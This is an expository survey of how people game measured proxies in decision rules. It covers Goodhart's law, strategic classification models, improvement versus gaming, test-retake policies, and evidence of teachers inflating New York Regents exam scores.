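# Gaming of measured features in automated decisions: proxy objectives, the cost of manipulation, and robust rules

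## Measures, targets and gaming: the basic model

Gaming, or manipulation, means raising a measured quantity that a decision depends on without raising what that quantity stands for. It is possible because decision-makers can rarely observe what they care about. A bank that wants to know who will repay a loan looks at a credit score, and a university that wants to know who can do the coursework looks at a test result. Repayment and ability are *targets*, the things a decision-maker wants to know or bring about. The credit score and the test result are *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for targets.

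Automated decisions rely heavily on proxies, because software that sorts applicants or filters spam has little else to use. People who know the proxy respond to it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives the examples of borrowers who open and close accounts to raise their credit scores and website owners who adjust their pages to rise in search rankings. A student who studies hard raises the test score by raising ability, which is *improvement* rather than gaming. The basic model treats every change in the proxy as gaming.

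### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, which came out of monetary economics. In the early 1970s, many money-demand functions, the equations economists used to link the amount of money people hold to incomes and interest rates, stopped working. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that the equation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the country's central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls turning this into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the original wording, reproduced in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

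That is a claim about a statistical relationship. It does not mention cheating, or even measurement. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was building on a formulation by Keith Hoskin, as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts. (Strathern's "target" is a number to hit, so in the terms defined above it is the proxy.)

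The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time. In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he proposed two "pessimistic laws" about any quantitative indicator that a society uses to make decisions. The more weight the decisions give the indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

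Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a department solves, illustrate both. Drawing on work by Jerome Skolnick, Campbell describes departments under pressure over a low rate that corrupted the number by failing to record some complaints, or by holding them back until they had solved the crime. The pressure also damaged criminal justice itself, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. In an employment office, rating staff by the number of cases they handled led to quick and useless interviews, and rating them by placements led them to concentrate on the people who were easiest to place.

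Campbell concedes that this evidence is mostly anecdotal, but his comparison of Chicago's votes with its census is suggestive. People trusted the census more than the vote, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thinks they were right to, because until recently no jobs, money or power had depended on the census.

Goodhart's law predicts that a relationship will fail, and Campbell's adds that the activity being measured will also suffer. Neither law specifies the size of the effect or its mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant list four mechanisms: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors; people with aims of their own respond to the proxy; the old relationship may not hold at extreme values; and interventions can move the proxy without passing through the target. The first two are easy to confuse because both leave the decision-maker with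 people who are worse than their scores suggest, but they call for quite different remedies.

### Selection on noise

Suppose that nobody games anything and the proxy is simply inexact:

P = T + e

Here T is the target, say ability, with mean μ and variance σ_T². The error e is independent of T and has mean zero and variance σ_e². A university that admits the applicants with the highest values of P gets people with high ability and also people who had a good day, so on average only part of a top scorer's lead over the mean reflects ability.

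The best straight-line prediction of T from P has a slope equal to the covariance of T and P divided by the variance of P. Since the error is independent of ability, the covariance of T with T + e is just the variance of T. The variance of P is the sum of the two variances. The prediction is therefore

E[T | P = p] = μ + k(p − μ), where k = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_e²).

If T and e are both normally distributed, this line gives the exact expected ability at each score. In any group of people chosen by score, average ability therefore exceeds the mean by k times as much as the average score does.

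Suppose a test has a mean score of 100, with a standard deviation of 12 in ability and 9 in the error. The variances are 144 and 81, so k = 144/225 = 0.64, and applicants who score 130 have an expected ability of 119.2. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model and shows that the correlation between proxy and target is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by that of the target. The square of this correlation is k. Even a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 therefore overstates its top scorers' lead over the mean by nearly a quarter on average.

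This is less serious than it sounds. Garrabrant (2017) points out in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the person with the highest score remains the best choice, since anyone with a lower score also has a lower expected target. The only mistake is to take the score at face value, and multiplying the lead by k corrects that. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four mechanisms, calls this form of the problem the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". A reply to Garrabrant, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, goes further and argues that selection on noise is not an instance of Goodhart's law at all, because the statistical regularity has not collapsed. The objection seems right, because selection does not change the relationship between score and expected ability. A university that estimated k ten years ago can go on using it.

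How well a proxy identifies the best candidates depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that with normal errors, the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. If the target is bounded and the errors follow an exponential distribution, scores above a certain point give no further information about the target. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, so that enormous errors are not all that rare, the correlation among top scorers turns negative, and choosing the highest score is no longer good advice even when nobody has cheated.

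### The strategic classification game

Gaming undermines the estimate of k because the university fitted its prediction to people who had no reason to inflate their scores, and next year's applicants will have one. Predicting the effect requires a model of how applicants respond, and the standard one comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015).

Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school admissions algorithm. Studies have found that the number of books in the parents' household correlates with a student's success at school, so in principle the algorithm should use it. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the number counts can buy books nobody will read. Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping the algorithm secret is a good defence, because information leaks, outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, and regulation requires openness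 in some public applications. They ask instead how well a decision-maker can do with a rule that everybody knows.

The game has two players. Jury makes the decisions, and Contestant is anyone subject to them. Each person starts with features x, drawn from a population with a known distribution, and a true classifier h labels the person +1 (qualified) or −1 (unqualified).

1. Jury publishes a rule f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features.
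2. Contestant reads the rule and may change the features from x to some y, at a cost c(x, y) that both players know.
3. Contestant picks the y that makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible. This is the *best response*, written Δ(x).
4. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), in other words the accuracy of the rule after people have responded to it.

Going from rejection to acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. A person the rule would reject therefore switches to the lowest-cost set of features that it would accept if the cost of switching is below 2, and otherwise changes nothing. A person the rule already accepts also changes nothing.

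Jury compares its decision with h(x), the label for the *original* features, so the model excludes improvement, and buying books cannot make anyone qualified. Jury's payoff also leaves out what Contestant spends, so a rule that sorts families correctly counts as perfect even if it makes thousands of them spend money pointlessly.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other replies. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that Brückner and Scheffer had already used the idea for spam filtering in 2011. The "strategic maximum" is Hardt and colleagues' term for the highest accuracy Jury can reach in the game.

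### A worked example

As an example of the model, suppose that ability is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100 and that applicants with ability 50 or above are qualified. Without gaming, the test score equals ability, with no noise. Applicants can raise their score, and each extra point costs 1/20 of the value of admission. For convenience, let that value be 1, although Hardt and colleagues use 2.

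The university publishes a cutoff of 50 because that cutoff perfectly separated the qualified from the unqualified in last year's scores, which nobody had a reason to inflate.

An applicant with ability 42 needs 8 more points to reach the cutoff. Gaining them costs 0.4 and admission is worth 1, so gaming leaves the applicant 0.6 better off. At ability 31 the cost is 0.95, so gaming is still worthwhile. At 30 the cost equals the value of admission, and below 30 the cost is higher. Everyone between 30 and 50 therefore adds exactly enough points to score 50, and nobody else adds any.

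The rule now admits everyone above 30, which is 70% of applicants instead of 50%. It wrongly admits the 20% who lie between 30 and 50, so two in seven of the people admitted are unqualified. The average ability of those admitted falls from 75 to 65. The people who game spend between 0 and 1 times the value of admission, and 0.5 on average. They are a fifth of all applicants, so spending averages 0.1 times the value of admission across all applicants.

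No applicant scores between 30 and 50, and a fifth of all applicants score exactly 50, though their average ability is 40. The test has not changed, but its scores, which used to predict ability perfectly, now predict it badly where the decision depends on them.

The damage depends on the reach of gaming, which is the largest number of points worth adding to gain admission. At a cost of 1/20 per point, the reach is 20 points. If the cost fell to 1/40, the reach would be 40 points, the rule would err on 40% of applicants, and spending would double to 0.2 per head. Spending rises when the cost per point falls because more people game the rule and each of them still spends half the value of admission on average.

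### Finding the best rule

The example has one score, so Jury only has to choose a cutoff. Real decisions use many features, and the number of possible rules is enormous. Whether Jury can find a good rule depends on the cost function.

Hardt and colleagues' main positive result concerns what they call separable costs. Roughly, each set of features has a cost, and moving from one set to another costs the difference, or nothing if the new set costs less. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, whoever makes the move. Suppose Jury accepts some complicated collection of feature sets. Anyone who finds it worthwhile to reach one of them would also find it worthwhile to reach the one with the lowest cost, so that one alone determines who gets in. Jury may as well accept every set that costs at least that much. The problem then reduces to choosing a single cutoff on the cost scale.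 An algorithm can go through the candidate cutoffs, work out from labelled examples who would reach each one, count the mistakes and keep the cutoff with the fewest.

With enough examples, the method runs quickly and comes as close as one likes to the strategic maximum, even when the true classifier h is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn. This is possible because the people being classified will change their features anyway, and those changes blur the fine detail that made h hard to learn.

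Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, getting close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This holds even if Jury knows the correct label of every member of the population and the costs behave like ordinary distances. An intermediate case is a cost that is the minimum of several separable ones, as when people have a few different ways to game. The running time of Hardt and colleagues' algorithm then grows exponentially with the number of ways. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) starts from the same intractability and studies less ambitious goals, such as finding rules that no small change would improve.

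Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 tips, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users post tips about places. They used 15 features and gave each a rough cost of change. Removing a web link has a high cost for a spammer, since the link is the point of the message, while adding words has almost none. They then gave their algorithm a deliberately wrong version of these costs and compared it with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming. Their algorithm was more accurate with even a small amount of gaming, and a hybrid of the two did better still over a good range of conditions.

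This is encouraging, since any real user of the method would make errors in the cost function. But it isn't evidence of how real spammers would behave, because the researchers computed the responses from the model, assuming that every spammer finds the best reply. They also describe their cost figures as "rather arbitrary".

### Naive, fixed-point and commitment rules

The cutoff of 50 in the example is a *naive rule*, one fitted to data collected before anyone had a reason to game it. A university would probably not keep it for long. After a year, the admissions office sees a cluster of weak students at exactly 50 and refits its rule to the new scores. The best fit rejects these students, so the cutoff moves to just above 50. Applicants then inflate their scores a little more to meet the new cutoff, and the office refits the rule again.

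If this process settles, it ends at a *fixed-point rule*, a rule that best fits the data people generate under it. In the example, the creeping stops once qualified applicants make up half of the heap, because rejecting the heap then no longer reduces errors. Frankel and Kartik describe the same sequence, from a naive designer to one who keeps adjusting the rule until it stops changing.

A *commitment rule* is the rule that does best when the designer accounts in advance for how people will respond to it. The designer announces it and keeps it, even if a different rule would fit the resulting data better. It is Jury's best move in the game above, and economists also call it the Stackelberg solution.

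The difference between the last two is easiest to see in the notation of performative prediction, a general theory of predictions that change what they predict, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Write D(θ) for the data that people generate in response to rule θ, and L(θ′, D) for the average error of rule θ′ on data D. Refitting means choosing, each year,

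θ_next = the θ′ that minimises L(θ′, D(θ_now)).

The designer searches for a better rule while holding the data fixed at last year's. A fixed-point rule is one that this step leaves unchanged. The commitment rule instead minimises L(θ, D(θ)), so the data change with each rule the designer considers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that checking for a fixed point requires only one rule and the data it produces, whereas checking for the best rule requires comparing all the candidates, each on the data it would produce.

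The two rules generally differ. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) stresses that fixed points are usually not optimal and that optimal rules are usually not fixed points. Perdomo and colleagues show that refitting converges to a rule near the commitment rule if people's behaviour shifts only mildly when the rule shifts and the error function is well behaved. The first condition fails for a sharp cutoff, where a one-point change alters the behaviour of a fifth of the applicants.

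Frankel and Kartik explain why a designer can sometimes do better by ignoring the best fit. They split the designer's loss into two parts. One is the error that remains even if the designer makes the best possible use of the data, and the other comes from using the data differently. A fixed-point rule makes the second part zero. But the rule also affects how much people game, and so how informative the data are, so it may be worth accepting some of the second loss to reduce the first. The designer has to commit to such a rule in advance, because it will be tempting to use the data fully once they arrive. Competition can make this commitment impossible, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores is at a disadvantage against banks that do not.

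Commitment does not always bring a gain. If everyone can game equally easily, as in the worked example, the most accurate rule can itself be a fixed point. The two differ because people vary in *gaming ability*, which is how easily a particular person can move the proxy.

### Wrong decisions and wasted effort

So far, "best" has meant most accurate. Frankel and Kartik state that their designer cares only about accuracy, not about the costs of manipulation, and the same is true of Jury. This may be a fair description of a bank choosing a lending rule. It is incomplete for a public authority, because the money and time that people spend on gaming are lost whoever gets admitted.

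The *welfare cost* of a rule therefore has two parts, the harm from wrong decisions and the resources spent on gaming. In the worked example, the naive rule makes 0.2 wrong decisions per applicant and causes spending of 0.1 admission values per applicant. Adding the two requires an exchange rate, so let w be the harm from each wrong admission, measured in admission values. The welfare cost per applicant is then 0.2w + 0.1. With w = 1 it is 0.3, and a university that counts only its own mistakes misses the third that comes from gaming.

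Under the cutoff of 50, only unqualified applicants spend anything, because qualified applicants already score 50 or more. The *social burden*, the average cost to a qualified person of being accepted, is therefore zero. The unqualified applicants who buy points still gain 0.5 each on average after the cost of those points. A higher cutoff would keep more of them out, but some qualified applicants would then have to buy points too.

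## Gaming and genuine improvement

In the worked example, applicants with ability between 30 and 50 raised their scores without raising their ability. Suppose instead that the only way to gain a point is to study until ability rises by a point, at the same cost. The same applicants respond in the same way, but now everyone the university admits has an ability of at least 50. The university makes no wrong decisions, and the average ability of all applicants rises from 50 to 52. The scores are identical in both cases, so a university that sees only the scores cannot tell whether its cutoff has done good or harm.

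Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate improvement from gaming by asking whether an action causes the target to rise. For a whole rule f, they compare the target Y before and after people respond:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

If I(f) is positive, the rule induces improvement, and otherwise it induces gaming. In the example, I(f) is 2 points when applicants study and 0 when they buy points. Because I(f) is an average, it can be positive even if many people are gaming.

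Miller and colleagues use the running example of a software company that looks at job applicants' contributions to open-source projects. Skilled engineers may contribute more because they are skilled, or people may become skilled by contributing. The company's past data could show the same correlation either way, but rewarding contributions produces better engineers only in the second case. Miller and colleagues also cite evidence that rewarding punctuality does not raise productivity, even though it intuitively seems like it would.

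### Applying the definition to hard cases

Studying for an exam is a clear case of improvement if the university wants to know what applicants have learned. If it wants to know how quickly they learn, studying raises their scores without making them learn faster. The definition can't be applied until someone specifies the target, and people who disagree about whether an activity is gaming may in fact disagree about the target.

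Paid coaching can mix genuine improvement with gaming. Teaching algebra to a student who didn't know it improves the ability the test is meant to measure, but teaching the quirks of the answer format may raise the score just as much without improving that ability. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), quote a list by Daniel Koretz, who writes on educational testing, of seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for the first three, which are working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and, last, cheating.

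Retaking a test without further study is gaming if the university counts the best result, because the applicant gets another chance at a lucky score without gaining any ability. If the university averages the results, retaking the test makes the score more accurate but doesn't raise its expected value.

A borrower who opens a new credit line and leaves it unused may get a better credit score, because existing debts are now a smaller share of the available credit. The borrower's income and debts haven't changed, so this looks like gaming, but the new credit line could itself affect the chance of repayment. It could raise that chance by getting the borrower through a bad month without a missed payment, or lower it by leading to more borrowing. Only evidence about what happens to such borrowers could show whether opening the line is gaming or genuine improvement.

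In Hardt and colleagues' example, parents who buy "an attic full of unread books" are gaming. Parents who buy the same books and read them to their children may not be, yet the university would record the same number for both families. This makes it hard to sort features into causal and non-causal ones. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that people often change something unobserved that then changes the feature, so the same feature can rise through gaming or through genuine improvement. It is therefore safer to apply those two labels to actions than to features.

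### Making the productive action worthwhile

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model starts from actions. A person has a fixed budget of effort and puts an amount x_j into each action j. The evaluator cannot see the effort, only features that depend on it:

F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j)

Here α_ji is how much a unit of action j contributes to feature i, and f_i is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator publishes a rule that turns the features into a score, and the person divides the effort to get the highest score.

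In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. A student can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which helps with both. Suppose a unit of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and a unit of studying adds 2 to each. Studying raises the test mark less than cheating does and the homework mark less than copying does, so if the grade depends on the test alone, the student cheats. But if the two marks count equally and returns are constant, a unit of studying adds 2 to the grade while a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. The student also studies at any other weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

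In general, whether a rule can encourage studying depends on whether the student can get the same marks by other means with less effort. Matching one unit of studying takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 in all, which is more effort than studying takes. If cheating and copying each added 5 per unit, matching it would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of a unit. The student could then match an honest student's marks with effort left over, and no rule that rewards higher marks could make studying worthwhile.

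Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test is exact. If no other mix of actions matches the desired one on every feature with less effort, some rule will induce it, and a weighted sum of the features is enough. The budget and the functions f_i affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

Spreading the weight over more measures can also encourage gaming. Suppose a teacher wants pupils to practise both algebra and essay writing, each of which adds 3 to its own mark, and a general exam trick adds 2 to both. If only one mark counts, practising that subject adds 3 to the grade and the trick adds 2. If both count equally, practising either subject adds only 1.5, while the trick still adds 2. More measures help when the productive action raises several of them at once, but do harm when the wasteful action does. Kleinberg and Raghavan use a structure like this to prove that finding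 the best mix of actions to encourage is NP-hard in general.

The model assumes that everyone has the same α values, that the evaluator knows them, and that people optimise perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass/fail decisions, more general costs and people who do not fully understand the rule. Even the simple version gives a reason not to aim for a rule whose outcome nobody can influence, because such a rule would end improvement as well as gaming.

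### Test retakes: effort or repetition

When a university accepts several attempts at a test, its rule for combining the scores affects how applicants spend their effort. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) compares two common policies for a test with a maths and a verbal section. *Single-sitting* counts the best complete attempt, while *superscoring* combines the best maths score and the best verbal score, even if they come from different attempts. Students in the model choose how much to study for each section, see their scores, and may then pay to retake the test once. Study for the first attempt also helps on the second, scores depend partly on luck, and both studying and retaking are less of a burden for richer students.

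A student who retakes the test without studying gains more from luck under superscoring than under single-sitting. Suppose each section score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 9 points. The better of two scores on a section is then on average 9/√π, or 5.1 points, above the student's true level. Superscoring uses the better score on each section, so the average of the two sections also rises by 5.1 points. Under single-sitting, the average rises by only 3.6 points, because good luck on one section often comes with bad luck on the other.

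If everyone retook the test in this way, neither bonus would matter much, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. The better of two tries is also a somewhat less noisy measure than a single try. Retakes do harm because some students can afford them and others cannot, and superscoring widens the gap between the two groups.

The policies also change how students prepare. Under single-sitting, a student who retakes the test has to keep studying both subjects, because a good maths score from the first attempt does not carry over. Under superscoring, a student with a lucky maths score can keep it and study only for the verbal section. Students who know this prepare less for the first attempt. Ling and colleagues show that when students gain more points from luck than they lose by studying less, total effort falls while scores rise. Superscoring rewards retaking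 the test more, and effort less, than single-sitting does.

However, if preparing for two subjects at once is harder than preparing for them one after the other, single-sitting will deter some able students with little money who would apply under superscoring. Superscoring gives the university an abler class than single-sitting only if there are enough of these students to make up for the inflated scores of the others.

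Ling and colleagues also simulated 10,000 students, using 2025 figures from the College Board, which runs the SAT. Under superscoring, 95.3% of the richest fifth retook the test, compared with 47.4% of the poorest fifth. They tried three corrections. One subtracts the expected luck bonus for the number of attempts. Another, the "variance tax", takes a weighted average of a student's best and worst attempts. The third adjusts scores separately for each wealth group so that the university rejects the same share of qualified students from each. Students count as qualified if they are in the top 5% by ability, and the poorest fifth makes up 5.0% of those students.

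| Policy | Qualified students rejected, poorest fifth | Qualified students rejected, richest fifth | Poorest fifth's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sitting | 76.0% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Superscoring | 76.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Variance tax | 64.0% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Correction for number of attempts | 52.0% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| Adjustment by wealth group | 16.0% | 15.1% | 6.0% |

The variance tax and the correction for attempts reduce the reward for retaking the test, and students in the model respond by changing how they study and retake. The adjustment by wealth group keeps the incentives of superscoring and corrects the results afterwards, yet it is the only policy that brings the error rates close together. Much of the poorest students' disadvantage in the model must therefore come from the cost of preparing. The figures for this group are fragile because it supplies only 25 of the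 top 500 students, so the fall from 76% to 64% amounts to three people.

This model's target is ability, meaning how efficiently a student turns study into proficiency. A university that also cared about how much its applicants learned would have another reason to prefer single-sitting.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

The teacher in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model knows in advance what effects studying and cheating have. Miller and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably design incentives for improvement without such knowledge.

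Their proof uses a hypothetical procedure that takes data and a list of costs, and either returns a rule that induces improvement or reports that none exists. Suppose someone knows that open-source contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. That person can name skill as the target, set the cost of changing contributions to zero, and make every other change prohibitively costly. If the procedure then returns a rule, contributions must affect skill; otherwise, skill affects contributions.

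Repeating this for every linked pair gives the direction of every causal link among the variables, which cannot generally be determined from observational data alone. Any procedure that always finds good incentives must therefore also solve this causal problem. The proof assumes that whenever one quantity causes another, some change to the first raises the second on average.

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) shows that a decision-maker can still get the causal knowledge by experiment. The decision-maker first publishes a rule that ignores every feature, then a series of rules that each reward one feature, and measures the average outcome under each rule. In the paper's linear model, the best rule weights each feature in proportion to the gain from rewarding it. The decision-maker doesn't need to know how people changed their features. But decisions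 are less accurate while the experiment runs, and the method works better for outcomes that arrive quickly, such as short-term loan repayment, than for those that take decades, such as professional success.

Rewarding the features that cause the target, instead of running the experiment, can make outcomes worse, as a toy example from Shavit and colleagues shows. A car insurer can see whether customers own a car and whether they have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Owning a car does not itself prevent accidents, but people who buy a new one drive more carefully to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches people something useful about other road users but also makes them more reckless. In the example, each unit of effort put into buying a car reduces accident costs by 2, while each unit put into getting the licence increases them by 1, even though the licence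 is the causal feature.

Exam marks do not cause knowledge, but students will learn if learning is the easiest way to raise their marks. Miller and colleagues prove that a rule using only a non-causal feature can similarly induce improvement if changing that feature together with its cause is easier than changing it alone.

### Causal features and the interests of applicants

Rules that anticipate gaming tend to be stricter, which usually hurts applicants. In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that such rules harm the people subject to them when features have no effect on outcomes. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study the case where some features do affect outcomes. In their model, a bank sees causal features, such as income, and spurious ones, such as education, which correlate with repayment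 only because of an unobserved factor, such as family background.

Suppose that borrowers repay if their income plus their family's support is at least 50, and that the support, which the bank cannot see, is either 0 or 10. Incomes from 40 up to 50 are then ambiguous. The bank looks only at income and sets its cutoff at 50. If applicants are willing to raise their income by up to 10 to get the loan, everyone in the ambiguous range moves up to 50 and repays. Those below 40 would have defaulted, and the bank rightly rejects them. The bank makes no mistakes, and would still make none if applicants were willing to raise their income by more. If it also counted education in an applicant's favor, some applicants would buy a certificate instead of raising their income, and some of those would default.

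Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result, under the strong assumption that everyone in the ambiguous range can get out of it at an acceptable cost. They also show that when chance affects repayment too, a rule trained on causal features still has bounded error after people respond, while a rule that uses all the features can have arbitrarily large error.

Whether applicants benefit depends on how long a view they take. If they care only about approval, a bank that starts to anticipate their responses makes them worse off on average, even when features do affect outcomes, because it approves fewer of them. Góis and colleagues then add a loss δ₂ that borrowers suffer if they get a loan and default. Writing δ for the value of approval, applicants gain on average if

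δ₂ > [C + δ(R + Q)] / (S + Q)

C is the average extra amount applicants spend on changing their features. R is the share of applicants who would have repaid but no longer get the loan, Q is the share who give up gaming and lose the loan, and S is the share who switch from gaming to improvement. Suppose S and Q are each 10%, R is 2%, and C is 3% of the value of approval. The right-hand side is then 0.15δ/0.20, so the stricter rule benefits applicants if a default costs them more than three quarters of the value of approval.

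S appears only in the denominator because people who switch avoid default and keep the loan, while those who quit avoid default by losing it. The more people improve, the easier the condition is to meet. This does not contradict the 2019 finding, which rests on counting approval as a gain whatever happened afterwards. But the condition concerns an average, and the 2% who would have repaid are plainly worse off. It is also supported only by theory and simulations.

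*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and borrowers who keep adjusting to each other over a long period. Unqualified borrowers can fake their information or improve, and faking costs much less. Better detection of faking and telling rejected applicants what they could change can each move these borrowers towards improvement. Retraining the lender's algorithm more quickly sometimes moves them away from it and leaves most of them gaming.

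### The cost of dropping non-causal features

Causal features are useful, but non-causal features often predict well too, so a bank that used only causal features could lose accuracy. Doctors, for example, use symptoms to diagnose an illness, though symptoms do not cause it.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models that used all the features with models that used only causal ones, on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained the models on one population and tested them on another. In every task, the models that used all the features were more accurate on both the old population and the new one. Restricting a model to causal features can exclude nearly all of them, as in predicting deaths in hospital, where it left 5 of 7,491.

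Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these populations did not differ in the way that matters. In three tasks with especially large gaps, they found that many non-causal features had kept almost the same relationship with the target, while several of the supposedly causal ones had not. In their synthetic data, the causal model performed worse than its competitor when the non-causal relationships held and better when they reversed. Nastl and Hardt do not really dispute this, since their simulations also showed that causal features do better only after a strong shift.

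Gaming can produce that kind of shift in features that are easy to change. The populations in Nastl and Hardt's study differed in other ways, such as by race in the diabetes task. The study is therefore good evidence about features that nobody has a reason to manipulate, but weak evidence about a published lending rule.

Even in lending, a causal feature can be easy to game. Income affects repayment, for example, but an applicant can lie about it on a form. A feature can also be hard to game without being causal. A past heart attack can be an effect of diabetes, but nobody would induce one to change a prediction. When people actually change a causal feature, their outcomes may change too, and *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) stresses that a model must then account for both changes.

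Simulations by Góis and colleagues suggest reducing the weight on a spurious feature rather than banning it outright. When applicants would spend only a little on changing their features, the most accurate rule still gave the spurious feature some weight. That weight fell as applicants became willing to spend more, and eventually reached zero. But if the bank had underestimated how much applicants would spend, a rule that used the spurious feature made many more mistakes than planned, while a rule based on the causal feature alone stayed accurate.

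## Gaming in schools, public benefits and health payments

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to real rules comes from large public programmes: school exams in New York, a poverty score in Colombia, a census of household assets in Indonesia and payments to health insurers in the United States. Teachers did the gaming in New York, local officials did most of it in Colombia, and insurers and the doctors they work with did it in the United States. This differs from the basic model, in which the person facing the decision does the gaming.

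### Bunching at a threshold

In the worked example, gaming left no applicants just below the cutoff and many exactly on it. The pattern is less sharp in real data, but researchers can use the dip just below a cutoff and the heap just above it to estimate how many scores have been manipulated. Economists call the heap *bunching*, and have used the same method to study taxpayers who report incomes just below the point where a higher tax rate starts.

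To measure the dip and the heap, researchers need the *counterfactual distribution*, meaning the scores that would have existed without gaming. Nobody can observe it, so they estimate it. They count the people at each score, set aside the scores near the cutoff, fit a smooth curve to the rest and extend the curve across the gap. If F_s is the actual number of people at score s and F̂_s is the number on the curve, then

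missing = Σ (F̂_s − F_s), over the scores just below the cutoff

excess = Σ (F_s − F̂_s), over the scores at or just above it

If gaming only moves exam papers from below the pass mark to at or above it, the number missing below should equal the excess at or above. Suppose the pass mark is 65, and a curve estimating the scores without gaming predicts 100 papers at each score from 60 to 65. The actual counts are 60 papers at each score from 60 to 64, and 300 at 65. That leaves 200 papers missing below the mark and 200 extra at it, so somebody has raised 40% of the 500 papers that should have narrowly failed.

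All this assumes that the distribution would be smooth without gaming, but it might be uneven for innocent reasons. If two different raw marks convert to the same reported score, that score will be about twice as common as its neighbours. Pupils who retake an exam until they pass also pile up above the pass mark. So do pupils who study just hard enough to pass, which is improvement rather than gaming. Researchers need other knowledge of how the scores were produced to rule out these explanations.

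The method can also miss gaming. If teachers added three points to every paper, the whole distribution would shift and no heap would appear.

### The New York Regents exams

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues applied this method in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019) to 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. To graduate from high school in New York State, pupils had to pass Regents exams in five core subjects. They needed 65 out of 100 for a Regents diploma, though older cohorts could earn a less prestigious local diploma with 55. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, and had to re-mark maths and science papers that first scored between 60 and 64.

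Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers pushed about 6% of all core exam scores over a pass mark, and 44% of those close enough for a small change to matter.

Innocent explanations don't account for the pattern. Pupils could not have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores. Dee and colleagues excluded retakes and corrected for uneven score conversion. State tests for younger pupils also had important cutoffs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and the scores show no break at them.

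Scores on the English exam suggest that the second marking did more than correct honest mistakes. One extra essay point usually added four points to the final score, which was enough for a paper at 61, 62, 63 or 64 to pass, but a paper at 60 would rise only to 64 and still fail. If teachers had been correcting random errors, papers moving up from 60 would have partly refilled the gap at 64. Instead, the gap at 64 was, if anything, larger than at the scores below it.

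The most convincing evidence came when the rules changed. In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an exposé of the scores, and in May the state banned schools from re-scoring papers. In 2012 some of the city's schools piloted central marking, and by June 2013 all the city's schools used it. The table gives the share of scores around 65 that teachers had raised.

| June exams | Marking | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
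|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, re-scoring allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school, re-scoring banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
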